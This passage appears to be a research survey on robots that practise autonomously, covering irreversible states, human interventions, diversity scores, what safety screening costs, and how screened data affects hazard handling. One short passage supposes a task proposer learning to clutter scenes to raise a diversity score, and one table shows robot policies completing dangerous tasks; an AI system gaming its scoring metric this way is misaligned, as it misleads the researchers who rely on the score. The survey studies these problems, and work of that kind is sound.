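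Their method, PAINT, gives the agent a reward for every step it spends in an irreversible state that is lower than any the task can give. If *R* is the lowest task reward, *ε* is a small extra penalty and *γ* is the discount on future rewards, then the total value of getting stuck is

(*R* − *ε*) / (1 − *γ*)

With *R* = 0, *ε* = 1 and *γ* = 0.99, this comes to −100. The agent learns to avoid actions that lead there.

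To apply the penalty, the agent has to know which states are irreversible, and only a person can tell it. The person doesn't need to label every step, which would take far too long, because an agent that gets stuck stays stuck until someone helps. They can start by checking the middle of a recording. If the agent was still free at that point, every earlier step was reversible, and if it was already stuck, every later step was irreversible. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the step where the agent got stuck. A recording of 10,000 steps needs about 14 labels.

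The labels also train a model to recognise irreversible states, so the agent can call for help without anyone watching. On simulated object-handling tasks, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. At SOAR's five steps per second, that would be about one call every 100 minutes. But the agent has to get stuck several times before it can recognise these states, which is acceptable if it only loses a sponge each time but much less so if it breaks a glass.

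According to *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), systems without resets have mostly relied on learned undo behaviour, compatible tasks or explicit curricula. Newer systems use foundation models for more of this work. *RoboClaw* (2026) still trains a separate reset policy for each skill. In *RADAR* (2026), a vision-language model plans the reset by reversing the task, starting with the last step. If the robot opened a drawer, put a sponge inside and closed it, the reset is to open the drawer, take out the sponge and close it again.

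This works only for steps the robot can undo. The coding agents in ENPIRE could write a routine to pull a graphics card out of its slot, but no routine can rejoin a zip tie the robot has cut.

### How often people step in

The best record of a long run comes from a system that doesn't choose its own tasks. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes stations that test robot policies day and night. The lead authors had also built SOAR, but here they wanted the scene to return to a similar starting state after every trial. For each task, they recorded about 100 demonstrations of putting things back, including after failed attempts, and trained a reset policy on them. A second model checks whether the reset worked, and the reset policy runs again if it didn't. If several tries fail, the system messages an on-call operator.

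In one 24-hour run, a robot opened and closed a drawer over about 850 episodes, and people had to step in three times. Each visit took about a minute, but the robot stood idle until someone came. Zhou and colleagues assume a wait of half an hour during the day and eight hours at night, which leaves about 19 useful hours out of 24, with far more time lost to waiting than to the visits themselves.

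A failed reset can also corrupt the data without stopping the robot. In a check of 50 trials of moving a toy eggplant to a sink, AutoEval wrongly recorded three successes, mainly because the reset had failed. If the eggplant is already in the sink when a trial starts, the trial looks like a success whatever the robot does. SOAR partly guarded against this by checking whether a task was already done before attempting it.

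Long practice also affects the robot itself. After about eight hours of continuous testing, the measured success rate of an unchanged policy began to drift, which the team attributed to overheating motors. The team now rests its inexpensive arms for 20 minutes every six hours. If a curriculum follows success rates, as RATs does, overheating could change what the robot practises even though the tasks are no harder.

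Work across a whole room still needs much more human help. In *RoboRSI* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a one-armed wheeled robot cleared objects from a floor into bins and buckets. Agents revised the robot's code between runs, but people chose the objects and destinations. The robot completed 104 runs totaling 24 hours of operation, and people restored the scene before each run.

| System | Setting | Length | Help from people |
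|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | Table | Up to 8 hours | None during the longest runs |
| Tether | Household objects within reach of a fixed arm | 26 hours, 1,946 attempts | 5 interventions, about a minute in total |
| AutoEval | One drawer | 24 hours, about 850 episodes | 3 interventions |
| RoboRSI | Floor, with bins and buckets | 104 runs, 24 hours in total | A reset before every run |
| AutoRT | Four office buildings | Seven months | Supervision, occasional resets and daily object swaps |

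Tether needed help in 0.26% of its attempts and AutoEval in about 0.35%, so the 0.5% in the earlier example is plausible. Some of those interventions were for problems with the robot rather than the objects, and both teams had designed their scenes so that the robot could keep working. A robot that invents its own tasks in an ordinary kitchen would probably get stuck more often.

People reset RoboRSI's scenes partly by choice, because resetting also let them vary the objects and their positions. But some failures required a person. In one run, the robot released an object outside its container. The operator ruled that a confirmed misplacement spoils the scene, so a person must reset it and the robot should not treat the fallen object as a new item to collect. In another run, the robot stopped with something still in its gripper and lost it while waiting at its dock. The operator then added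 a rule that the robot should freeze and ask for confirmation if its grip fails.

AutoEval lists reliable room-scale resets among the challenges for future work. None of the runs in the table shows a robot practising for days in a lived-in home without someone fixing problems.

### Damage that no single task causes

Screening checks whether the next task is acceptable, so it can miss problems that build up over many tasks. Each 5 cm push of a bowl to the left may be acceptable, but nine pushes leave the bowl 45 cm closer to the edge of the table. A robot that clears a counter by putting things on the floor may do nothing wrong on any one attempt and still leave a dozen objects in a doorway.

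AutoRT's screener couldn't catch this because it received only a list of proposed tasks. AutoRT's constitution limits what the robot may handle but has no rule about the condition in which it should leave a room. Success detectors have a similar gap. If the task was to put a sponge in a bowl, a detector checks only the sponge and the bowl, so the attempt passes even if the arm knocked over a mug on the way.

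IVE's verifier comes closest to checking the whole scene, but it looks for problems with the next plan, and its record covers only recent moves. A bowl that shifts a centimetre each time will look almost unchanged from one attempt to the next.

A better check would compare the room with a much earlier state that people had approved. Suppose a kitchen starts the day with 12 objects within the robot's reach. After 200 attempts at tasks that all passed screening, one object is missing and two are on the floor where the arm can't reach them. The remaining nine allow 72 ordered pairs of objects, 45% fewer than the original 132.

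Counting the tasks that are still possible is better than measuring how much has moved. Some movement is useful, and Liang and colleagues rely on it to vary the starting positions in Tether. Movement becomes a problem when the robot can no longer restore the earlier arrangement. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a related measure for simulated agents, relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been.

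The phrase "than they would otherwise have been" matters in a shared building. If an office worker takes a mug home, a simple comparison with the morning's photograph would wrongly attribute the missing mug to the robot. To separate the robot's changes from other people's, the system would need a record of which objects the robot had touched, or images from just before and after each attempt.

Checking reachability also misses some hazards. A person could trip over a mug in a walkway even if the robot can easily pick it up. The check would therefore need a separate, human-written list of hazards, such as liquid on the floor, open drawers, blocked exits, and anything left on a stove or heater.

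The right interval between checks depends on how quickly things go wrong. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of losing an object, a check every 200 attempts would find one more object missing on average, while a check every 20 would usually find nothing new. It is worth checking much more often for objects near an edge, because the robot can still move them back. When something happens that the robot can't undo, the safest response is to stop and call someone, even if that means standing idle until morning.

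## Measuring variety and what safety screening costs it

A robot can leave a room in good order and still collect nearly identical recordings. Researchers check for this with a diversity score, which measures how varied a set of tasks or episodes is. Ahn and colleagues judged AutoRT mainly by such scores because they thought methods for learning from its data were still too imperfect for a fair evaluation. But robotics has no widely accepted measure of diversity, as Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*. Each score captures some kinds of variety and misses others, which also limits how well it can measure the variety lost to safety screening.

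### Distance between instructions

AutoRT's simplest score uses only the wording of the tasks. A sentence encoder turns each instruction into an embedding of 512 numbers, scaled to a length of 1, and the score is the average distance between pairs of embeddings. Here is an example with three instructions and invented distances:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| "Pick up the cup" and "grab the mug" | 0.52 |
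| "Grab the mug" and "wipe the table" | 1.00 |
| "Pick up the cup" and "wipe the table" | 1.41 |

The score is (0.52 + 1.00 + 1.41) / 3, or about 0.98.

Two embeddings at right angles, which have nothing in common, are √2 or 1.414 apart. Two opposite embeddings are 2 apart, but the members of a large set can't all be opposite to each other, so 1.414 is in effect the highest possible average. Ahn and colleagues call it "optimal". They compared AutoRT with three earlier projects whose tasks people had designed:

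| Source of the instructions | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Language Table | 0.988 |
| BC-Z | 1.070 |
| RT-1 | 1.073 |
| AutoRT, scenes described by PaLI | 1.100 |
| AutoRT, scenes described by FlexCap | 1.137 |
| "Optimal" | 1.414 |

AutoRT's lead over RT-1 is between 2.5% and 6%. PaLI and FlexCap are vision-language models. The team noticed that FlexCap described objects in more detail than PaLI, especially their colours, so some of FlexCap's higher score may come from extra adjectives.

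The average also says little about how many different tasks there are. Ten completely unrelated instructions, each copied a hundred times, would score 1.27, well above AutoRT. The Vendi score avoids this problem by estimating the effective number of distinct items. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items and calculates the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. If two of three episodes are identical and the third is completely different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the Vendi score is

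exp(−⅔ ln ⅔ − ⅓ ln ⅓) ≈ 1.89

The thousand copied instructions would score 10.

Neither calculation can detect variety of motion from text alone. "Pick up the stapler" and "pick up the banana" may be far apart in wording, but AutoRT's scripted routine performs them in almost the same way. "Open the drawer" and "open the bottle" have similar wording but require very different movements.

### Distance from earlier images

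AutoRT's other score uses images. A vision model turns the first and last images of each episode into an embedding, and a clustering program sorts the embeddings into 1,000 groups. A new episode's score is the distance from its embedding to the nearest group's centre, so an episode that looks unlike those recorded before scores high.

By this measure, all three of AutoRT's ways of collecting data produced more variety than the RT-1 dataset, with teleoperation highest. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the more varied surroundings. The score leaves out everything between the first and last images, so sliding a cup across a table and lifting it over a bowl would count as the same if the cup started and finished in the same places.

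When robots spoke this score aloud in the pilot study, supervisors raised it by tilting tables and overturning bins. Neither change required the robot to do anything new. It could pick up the same can in the same way and still score higher because the bin behind it was on its side.

Unusual backgrounds may well help a policy cope with unfamiliar rooms, but treating this score as a general measure of progress is risky. For example, a proposer rewarded for a high score could learn to clutter the scene before every pick.

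### State entropy

IVE, the system that rearranges objects on a table, describes each arrangement as a graph, so Lee and colleagues could count how often the robot reached each one. If *p*(*s*) is the share of visits to arrangement *s*, the state entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*)

A robot that visits four arrangements equally often has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. One that makes 97% of its visits to one arrangement and 1% to each of the other three has an entropy of only 0.17, although it has seen the same four.

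IVE's entropy was 4.1 to 7.8 times that of reinforcement-learning methods that reward unfamiliar observations. Entropy is logarithmic, so these figures are not ratios of the number of arrangements found. Raising entropy from 1 to 3, for example, raises the effective number of arrangements from about 3 to about 20. IVE also reached 82% to 122% of the scene diversity of expert humans who controlled the robot through the same tools. Lee and colleagues built the scoring graphs with a different method from IVE's own, so IVE's errors in perceiving the tabletop could not by themselves raise its score.

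All of IVE's moves came from a small set of pick-and-place routines, so it could keep raising its entropy without learning to push, pour or wipe.

### Measuring the movement itself

Ahn and colleagues plotted the paths of AutoRT's arms and found that teleoperated motion was much more varied than scripted motion, but they didn't score the difference. Since scripted picks made up about 95% of the episodes, AutoRT's data probably has far less variety of motion than its other two scores suggest.

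Some measures of variety in motion are simple. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) uses the average distance between trajectories and how much their endpoints, directions and lengths vary. But identical movements can look varied just because the objects are in different places.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove that effect before measuring in *Geometric Entropy*. They take the part of each recording in which the gripper moves freely towards its target and reduce it to 50 evenly spaced points. They then shift the path so that it ends at a common point, rotate it to match the target's orientation, and divide it by the distance from start to finish. This leaves only the shape of the path. Their score is the logarithm of the shapes' total variance plus the logarithm of the effective number of independent ways the shapes vary.

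In one simulated task, the arm moved to a cube either directly or through an extra point on a 10 cm circle above it. Near-identical direct approaches scored 2.90. The score rose to 3.67 when the extra point could be anywhere on the circle, but only to 3.00 when it was always on the same side, even though the detour was just as large. The measure therefore distinguishes a mixture of routes from a consistent detour. It does not cover grasping, insertion or other contact, so it would miss much of the difference between wiping and picking.

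Sirigiri and colleagues instead measure variety using whole recordings, including images, robot positions and commands. Their variety score correlated strongly with policies' success rates (0.74 to 1.00, depending on the task). But the datasets also differed in size, and larger datasets usually have more variety and produce better policies. A fairer test compared policies trained on equal numbers of demonstrations, chosen either for variety or at random. Choosing for variety usually gave better policies, though on some tasks the difference was negligible when there were few demonstrations.

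### Which kinds of variety help

A high variety score is useful only if the kind of variety it measures improves the policy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They drew three datasets of equal size from AgiBot World, a large teleoperated collection, and pretrained the same model on each. They then trained each version on the same four tasks, which included pouring water and folding shorts, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

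| Pretraining data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Few scenes | 0.33 |
| Few skills, chosen to suit the four tasks | 0.36 |
| Full range of scenes and skills | 0.46 |

The dataset with few skills did worse than the full-range dataset, even though a larger share of its episodes contained the skills the tasks needed (71% against 59%). With new objects and surroundings, variety of scenes mattered more than variety of skills. The full-range dataset led the few-scenes dataset by 0.13 and the few-skills dataset by 0.08.

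*EgoVerse* (2026) found much the same with recordings of people. With the hours of data held fixed, adding scenes was the most reliable way to improve performance in new places. Adding demonstrators clearly helped with folding clothes, but less reliably with putting a cup on a saucer.

Variety in how people carry out a task can even make a policy worse. Operators often follow the same path at different speeds, which gives the policy conflicting examples of how far to move next. When Shi and colleagues evened out these speeds, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain they got from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

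The evidence on varying the shape of movements is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that some variety usually helped but too much hurt, because the policy couldn't tell which route to follow. For π0.5, a VLA already trained on a large amount of robot data, more variety only lowered success. Yet Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, improved the same model by training it on several different solutions to each task. In simulation, its average success on four tasks was 62%, compared with 40% using the best alternative source of data. On a real robot, the figures were 78% and 39%.

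Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the variety was produced. Luo and colleagues added detours that taught the policy little about the task. Park and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find different solutions and rewarded variety only when the attempt succeeded, which exposed the policy to more of the situations it might drift into. They too found that success peaked at a moderate level of variety. Success also correlated more closely with the variety of the whole dataset than with the number of different solutions from a single starting position.

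Knowing several ways to do a task may be especially useful for a robot with a safety filter that can override its movements, because a policy that has learned only one way has few alternatives when the filter blocks it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of data, demonstrating more ways to do a task raised the rate of safe success on two tabletop tasks.

A model can absorb only so much variety. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), SmolVLA, a small VLA, learned to pick named objects from completely random layouts, but increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 episodes did not meaningfully improve its performance. Ahn and colleagues also warn that AutoRT's data is hard to learn from because it contains few examples of each task.

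This evidence supports AutoRT's search for new rooms and objects, and suggests that its visual score measures a useful kind of variety. But the studies of scene variety used demonstrations of many skills. A robot can't learn to wipe from 73,000 attempts at picking things up, even if they come from many different kitchens. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) adds that even a wide range of tasks doesn't guarantee that a robot will encounter the physical conditions it needs to handle.

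### How many good tasks screening throws out

AutoRT's published counts can be used to estimate how many acceptable tasks screening removes. In ordinary scenes, the number of acceptable tasks fell from 228 to 200. In hazardous scenes, with the constitution in both prompts, it fell from 35 to 25.

| Scenes | Acceptable tasks proposed | Wrongly rejected | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
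| Ordinary | 228 | 28 (12%) | 9% to 17% |
| Hazardous | 35 | 10 (29%) | 16% to 45% |

The screener rejected 45 tasks in the ordinary scenes, so 62% of the tasks it rejected were good ones. Ahn and colleagues argue that rejecting too much is better than rejecting too little, and for a robot in an office they are surely right. Replacing a lost task usually takes only another call to a language model.

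The higher rate in hazardous scenes is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Harmless tasks there may be more likely to mention something dangerous, as in moving a cup away from the scissors. The paper doesn't list the wrongly rejected tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

It would be natural to blame the constitution for these losses, but the counts don't support that. This table shows how many acceptable tasks each version of the screener lost in the hazardous scenes:

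| Prompt used to propose tasks | Acceptable tasks | Lost without constitution | Lost with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, without constitution | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary, with constitution | 35 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 15 (26%) | 11 (19%) |

In the last condition, the screener with the constitution wrongly rejected one more acceptable task than the screener without it, and caught eight more unsuitable ones. Across all three conditions, it wrongly rejected slightly fewer acceptable tasks. That difference could be chance, and the version without the constitution still had worked examples that rejected heavy and two-handed tasks. Even so, most of the wrong rejections seem to come from having a language model make a second judgment, with or without the constitution, and a better model should make fewer of them.

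### Whole categories of task

The rate of wrong rejections covers only tasks that people considered acceptable. It leaves out tasks the rules exclude on purpose and tasks the proposer never suggested because the same rules were in its prompt.

| Rule | Examples of what it removes | Could a one-armed robot do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sharp | Cutting string, opening a package with scissors, putting away knives | Often |
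| Nothing electrical | Plugging in a charger, moving a tablet, pressing a button on a coffee machine | Often |
| No people, animals or living things | Handing someone a cup, repotting a plant | Sometimes |
| Nothing heavier than a book | Carrying a full water jug, moving a couch | Rarely |
| Nothing that needs two arms | Opening a bottle, peeling a banana | No |

The last two rules mostly describe the robot's limits. They reduce variety only a little, because the robot couldn't have collected good examples of the excluded tasks anyway. The first three rules reduce it more, because they exclude cutting, handing objects to people, and many tasks that involve plugging things in. These tasks involve movements that ordinary picking and placing doesn't teach. AutoRT applied its rules loosely, so a few such tasks still got through.

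A diversity score could easily fail to reflect this loss. Suppose a robot practises 20 unrelated kinds of task equally often, and the rules remove three of them. The Vendi score falls from 20 to 17, a drop of 15%, but the average distance between instructions falls only from 1.343 to 1.331, less than 1%. If screening instead removed 12% of the tasks at random, neither score would change much. The robot could make up for random losses by proposing more tasks, but extra proposals would not restore a category that the rules forbid.

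A robot could practise some of the lost movements more safely. It could cut modelling clay with a blunt plastic knife, or use a plug that isn't connected to anything. People would have to supply the props and write exceptions into the rules, since a screener that works from text alone would probably reject "cut the clay with the knife".

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to have measured the variety of a real robot's self-proposed tasks both before and after safety screening. Ahn and colleagues scored variety only after screening, when they compared PaLI and FlexCap using tasks generated for 70 scenes. Scoring the same lists before screening would have taken very little extra work.

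The nearest result comes from simulation. *FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks each generated task for feasibility, first from the scene and then by having a simulated robot attempt it. The share of feasible tasks rose from 12.6% without checks to 92.1% with them. The final 352 tasks were also more varied than those of GenSim-V2, an earlier generator, with an average similarity between task descriptions of 0.158 against 0.288. But because this compares two generators, it doesn't show whether FATE's checks made its own tasks more or less varied.

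FATE also tries to repair a faulty task before rejecting it. It might swap a raw egg for a ready meal before a microwave task, or shrink an object that doesn't fit. Repairs saved 298 of 333 faulty tasks, which suggests that rejecting faulty tasks outright may discard many good ideas with small flaws. A real robot can't shrink an object, but it could change "cut the string with the scissors" to "untie the string". The repairs dealt with feasibility, though, so a repaired task would still need a safety check.

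Park and colleagues filtered completed movements instead of proposals, removing successful attempts that involved unwanted contact or too much force. Only 31% of successes passed the filter on one task and 24% on another. When they also penalised such contact during training, the rates rose to 50% and 46%. Preventing bad attempts therefore wasted less data than filtering alone, much as AutoRT's proposer did better with the rules in its prompt. In their main results, they report the variety of the filtered data but not of the discarded data.

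### The missing experiment

The first stage needs no robot, only photographs, a proposer, a screener and people to label the tasks:

1. Collect several hundred photographs of real rooms, including enough with blades, appliances, people and animals to test each rule.
2. Generate tasks for every photograph twice, with and without the rules in the proposer's prompt, and keep everything the model suggests.
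3. Have people label each task as acceptable or unsuitable without knowing what the screener decided. They should also record the action, the type of object and any rule the task breaks.
4. Screen both lists. For comparison, delete the same number of tasks from each photograph's list at random.
5. Compare the acceptable tasks that remain, using the Vendi score and a plain count of the different combinations of action and object.

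The random deletions are important because any shorter list tends to contain fewer distinct tasks. If screening reduces variety no more than random deletion does, the loss comes only from having fewer tasks, and generating more proposals will fix it. If screening reduces variety further, the labels will show which actions and objects have disappeared. Labellers should mark a harmless task as acceptable even when it breaks a rule, because otherwise the experiment won't measure the variety lost to the rules themselves.

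About 100 acceptable tasks from each category would be enough to estimate that category's rate of wrong rejections to within ten percentage points. For ten categories, labelling the 1,000 acceptable tasks would take roughly three hours at ten seconds each, plus time to label the unsuitable ones.

The second stage would test whether the lost variety affects a policy's performance. Researchers could collect equal numbers of episodes from the screened list and from the full list of acceptable tasks, train the same policy on each set, and test both versions on tasks from neither list. They should measure the arm's movements as well as the images and instructions, because the usual scores miss the movements. The rejected tasks would need a simulator or a teleoperator with harmless props, because running them unattended in a real office would defeat the purpose of screening.

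## Whether screened data leaves robots unprepared for hazards

A robot that never practises near knives, cables or people will still encounter them once it is deployed. Someone may leave a bread knife on the counter it is wiping, or reach across its path. If none of its training data covers such situations, screening that was meant to make practice safer may make the deployed robot more dangerous.

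This argument rests on a known weakness of imitation learning. Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboCoEvo* that small errors build up and carry a policy into situations its demonstrations rarely covered. Suppose a policy goes wrong on one step in 1,000, and each attempt takes 100 steps. It averages 0.1 bad steps per attempt if it corrects every mistake immediately, but about five if it never recovers because it has no examples of how to.

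A robot may lack examples of mistakes as well as hazards, because failed attempts are often filtered out too. SOAR retrained only on attempts marked as successes, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* notes that researchers often discard failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

Removing the screen wouldn't be enough to prepare robots for hazards. AutoRT's scripted picking failed about four times in five, so unscreened practice with knives would mostly have produced recordings of missed and dropped knives. A robot needs examples of handling hazards well, which it can't yet produce on its own.

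A robot trained on screened data may lack any of three abilities it needs around hazards. When wiping a counter near a knife, for example, it has to recognise the danger, refuse a task such as handing the knife to a child, and recover if its cloth drags the knife to the counter's edge. Researchers have measured refusal on a real robot arm, recognition mostly in images and video, and recovery mostly on harmless tasks.

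### Skills carry over to dangerous tasks

The closest test of safe-only data comes from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*. They trained VLAs only on safe demonstrations, then gave them dangerous tasks that required almost the same movements. Handing a toy to a baby, for example, becomes handing over a knife. On a real arm, they used a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless stand-ins for other hazards, with 100 trials per condition:

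| Dangerous task | Success on safe version | Dangerous task completed | Completed after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Insert something into a power outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette unsafely | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |

A policy trained only on safe tasks still completed dangerous ones almost as often as safe ones, because the same movements worked for both. In simulation, the two success rates rose together as training continued. The policy's training data included no examples of holding back.

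The refusal training added as many refusals as there were safe demonstrations. In a refusal, the arm approaches the work area and then returns to a safe position. Average success on the safe tasks barely changed (46.0% before, 47.4% after). A program can generate the refusals in simulation, so nobody has to practise the dangerous task. But HazardArena builds them from the same scenarios it uses for testing, so the results don't show whether a robot would refuse a hazard it had no examples of. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved safe and dangerous versions that were hard to tell apart.

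Stopping a task partway is a separate problem. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a policy they had retrained. A policy retrained only on permitted tasks still finished the forbidden one in at least 99.7% of runs on each of two sets of tasks. Teaching the policy to hold still as well reduced the rates to 3.4% and 0.3%.

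Stopping can also cause harm if the robot drops what it is carrying. Across three sets of tasks, Liu and colleagues recorded no drops or other physical incidents with the holding policy. A policy taught to return to its starting position, as in HazardArena, had incidents in 4.1% of runs.

Holding still is a better response when a task involves a wine bottle than when it involves a burning cloth, so the team used it only for tasks where a scripted hold had worked. Their method also requires demonstrations of the forbidden task, because it keeps the images and replaces the actions with a command to hold. If screening has removed every recording of that task, there is nothing to relabel, though simulation or teleoperation with harmless props could supply the recordings.

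### An analogy with filtered text

Experiments on language models offer a loose analogy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data left a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. But the paper also discusses two studies in which researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust, even after safety training. They suspect that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

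HazardArena's results look more like the toxic-text case. Filtering can remove specialised facts that a model can't work out from the remaining data, but a robot that can pass someone a toy already has most of the skill it needs to pass them a knife.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful text to explain the harm instead of deleting it. Relabelling a forbidden demonstration with the command to hold still is a rough equivalent for robots. The analogy is weaker for recognizing hazards, because the language-model experiments filtered the pretraining data itself. Screening a robot's practice data doesn't change its pretraining, so a VLA still starts from a model that has seen many images and descriptions of knives.

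### Recognising danger without practising near it

Pretraining seems to supply a good deal of knowledge about danger. HazardArena used Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose vision-language model, as a separate safety judge. The model flagged all of the electrical and fire hazards and 93% of the threats to people. However, it missed every property hazard, which covers loss of or damage to someone's belongings, and wrongly flagged a third of the safe fire-related scenes.

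The VLAs also contained vision-language models, yet they carried out the dangerous tasks. Zixing Chen and colleagues suspect that training on actions suppresses these models' knowledge of danger or fails to connect it to movement. That is plausible, but the judge was a different model, so its answers don't show whether the models in the VLAs could recognize the dangers.

In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) showed three vision-language-action models about 1,500 videos of household accidents, such as a robot dropping a mug or starting a kitchen fire, with the instruction "complete the household task". The models' internal signals changed as the harm appeared, but about two-thirds of the difference disappeared after the researchers allowed for motion and other visual changes. In most settings, the models' first movement was towards the danger.

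Neither result shows whether the models recognised the danger. The signals may have responded to sudden changes in the image. The study also didn't compare the movements with those in calm scenes, and since an arm normally moves towards objects, it might have moved the same way before the accident.

If a policy's actions don't reflect what it has learned, a separate layer could enforce explicit constraints while the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025) argues for this approach because safety training usually penalises unsafe actions without ruling them out. The evidence is strongest for collisions, where SafeHarness's route checks worked far better than repeating the rule to the model.

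But such a layer can act only on hazards it detects, and it needs a suitable response to them. HazardArena's judge checks the scene at the start and about every 20 steps, and can replace the policy's action with a command to hold. Holding may prevent a robot from picking up a knife, but it won't get a knife safely out of a tangled cloth.

### Learning to recover

The best matched comparison of successes and recoveries used a harmless task. Qi and colleagues took a policy for picking up rubbish in a simulated house and trained it on roughly equal amounts of different extra data. They then ran 40 trials of each version:

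| Extra training data | Average share of goals met | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 17 of 40 |
| Successful attempts only | 64% | 14 of 40 |
| Recoveries, with a separate program for each failure | 27% | 8 of 40 |
| Recoveries, with one program for each type of failure | 84% | 23 of 40 |

Adding more successes made almost no difference to the policy's performance. Adding recoveries helped when similar failures had similar solutions, but made the policy much worse when each failure had its own solution. Keeping whatever a robot improvises after a mistake could therefore do more harm than good.

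These figures come from one task. The full method, which used GPT-6 Astra to write the recovery programs, also raised average success over two rounds from 79% to 93% on one set of 50 simulated tasks and from 79% to 91% on another set of ten.

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned real robots' failed attempts into corrected examples. For each moment in a failed attempt, the system looks for a similar moment in a successful one and uses it to generate several alternative actions. One model predicts where each action would lead, and another picks the action with the most promising result. The policy then trains on that action instead of the one that failed.

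After two rounds of 20 attempts per task, average success on seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but didn't demonstrate corrections during these rounds. On the five tasks the team studied most closely, success rose from 41.3% to 85.3%. It reached only 62.7% with training on the same attempts without corrections, so the corrections account for about half of the gain.

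Some of this ability came from harmless practice. Before the two rounds, the robot made about 400 autonomous attempts at simple tasks proposed by a vision-language model, such as closing a drawer. These attempts, including the failed ones, helped the prediction models learn how the robot's actions changed a scene. Without them, final success on the five tasks was only 65.3%.

The method works best on small mistakes. Hanzhi Chen and colleagues examined 37 failures and judged that in 8 of them the scene had changed too much for the robot to finish the task. The system should not have tried to correct these 8, but it still used corrections for 18% of the frames after the error. A pointless correction is unlikely to matter much after a missed grasp, but after a spill it could teach a robot to carry on when it should stop and call someone.

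Better recovery data can be collected without real accidents. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people set up failures and correct them with their own hands, which produces over ten times as much valid data per hour as teleoperation. The method then needs only a few robot demonstrations. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes using a generative model to turn recordings of successes into failures paired with corrections when real failures would be expensive or unsafe to collect. Harmless props are another option.

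None of these recovery experiments tested what a robot does after it has cut something, spilled a hot drink or hit a person, so it is unknown whether those lessons would carry over to the real hazard. Of the three abilities, recovery near a real hazard has the least evidence.

### Training among simulated hazards

A simulator lets a robot make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, placed five kinds of hazard in simulated homes: tight corners, obstacles that had moved out of view, clusters of fragile objects, things balanced on edges, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The policy earned reward for its task and a cost for each safety violation. Training then aimed to

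maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *b*

where *b* is a limit chosen by the researchers. The algorithm gives cost a weight, which it raises when violations exceed the limit and lowers when they fall below it. A fixed penalty can't adjust in this way, so it may be too weak to prevent violations or so strong that the robot barely moves.

SafeVLA's violation score was on average 83.58% lower than that of FLaRe, a similar method that trained only for task success, and its success rate was slightly higher. In scenes designed to make the task impossible, SafeVLA's average violation score was 2.2, against 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. The team also ran a trained policy on a real robot, but only to demonstrate picking things up.

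Safety tests also have to measure task success, because a robot that does nothing will rarely cause damage. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added scores from CLIP, an older image-text model, to constrained training for simulated driving. In the hardest of three traffic settings, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the share in which the car incurred no costs and achieved little rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. In the easiest setting, the high-cost share more than doubled. In a separate racing test, there was no evidence that the CLIP scores predicted collisions.

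Newer methods try to apply safety training more selectively or avoid physical accidents altogether. *ShieldVLA* (2026) intervenes only in states that a learned model flags as infeasible under the safety constraints, instead of trading safety against success in every state. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains on outcomes predicted by a video model, including the risk of collision.

Screening out dangerous tasks also doesn't guarantee safe recordings. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked ordinary simulated tasks for problems such as excessive force, tilted objects and disturbed surroundings. Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop trials, yet broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of those trials. A success detector that checks only whether the robot reached the goal would pass many of these attempts, and the robot would then learn from them.

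Unsafe attempts can be useful for training if they are labeled correctly. Fan and colleagues trained one policy to prefer safe attempts over unsafe ones, which raised its share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%. The scenes contained no people, so the result doesn't show whether this training reduces injuries.

### Isolating the effect of screening

One SafeVLA experiment comes close to measuring how hazard-free practice affects safety. Borong Zhang and colleagues repeated the training in one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard. On an object-finding task, the cost of violations was 5.01, compared with 1.85 after training among hazards. But success also fell, from 86.5% to 64.5%. The simpler rooms probably left the policy worse at navigating, which leads to more collisions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing hazards from the effect of training in one-room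 scenes.

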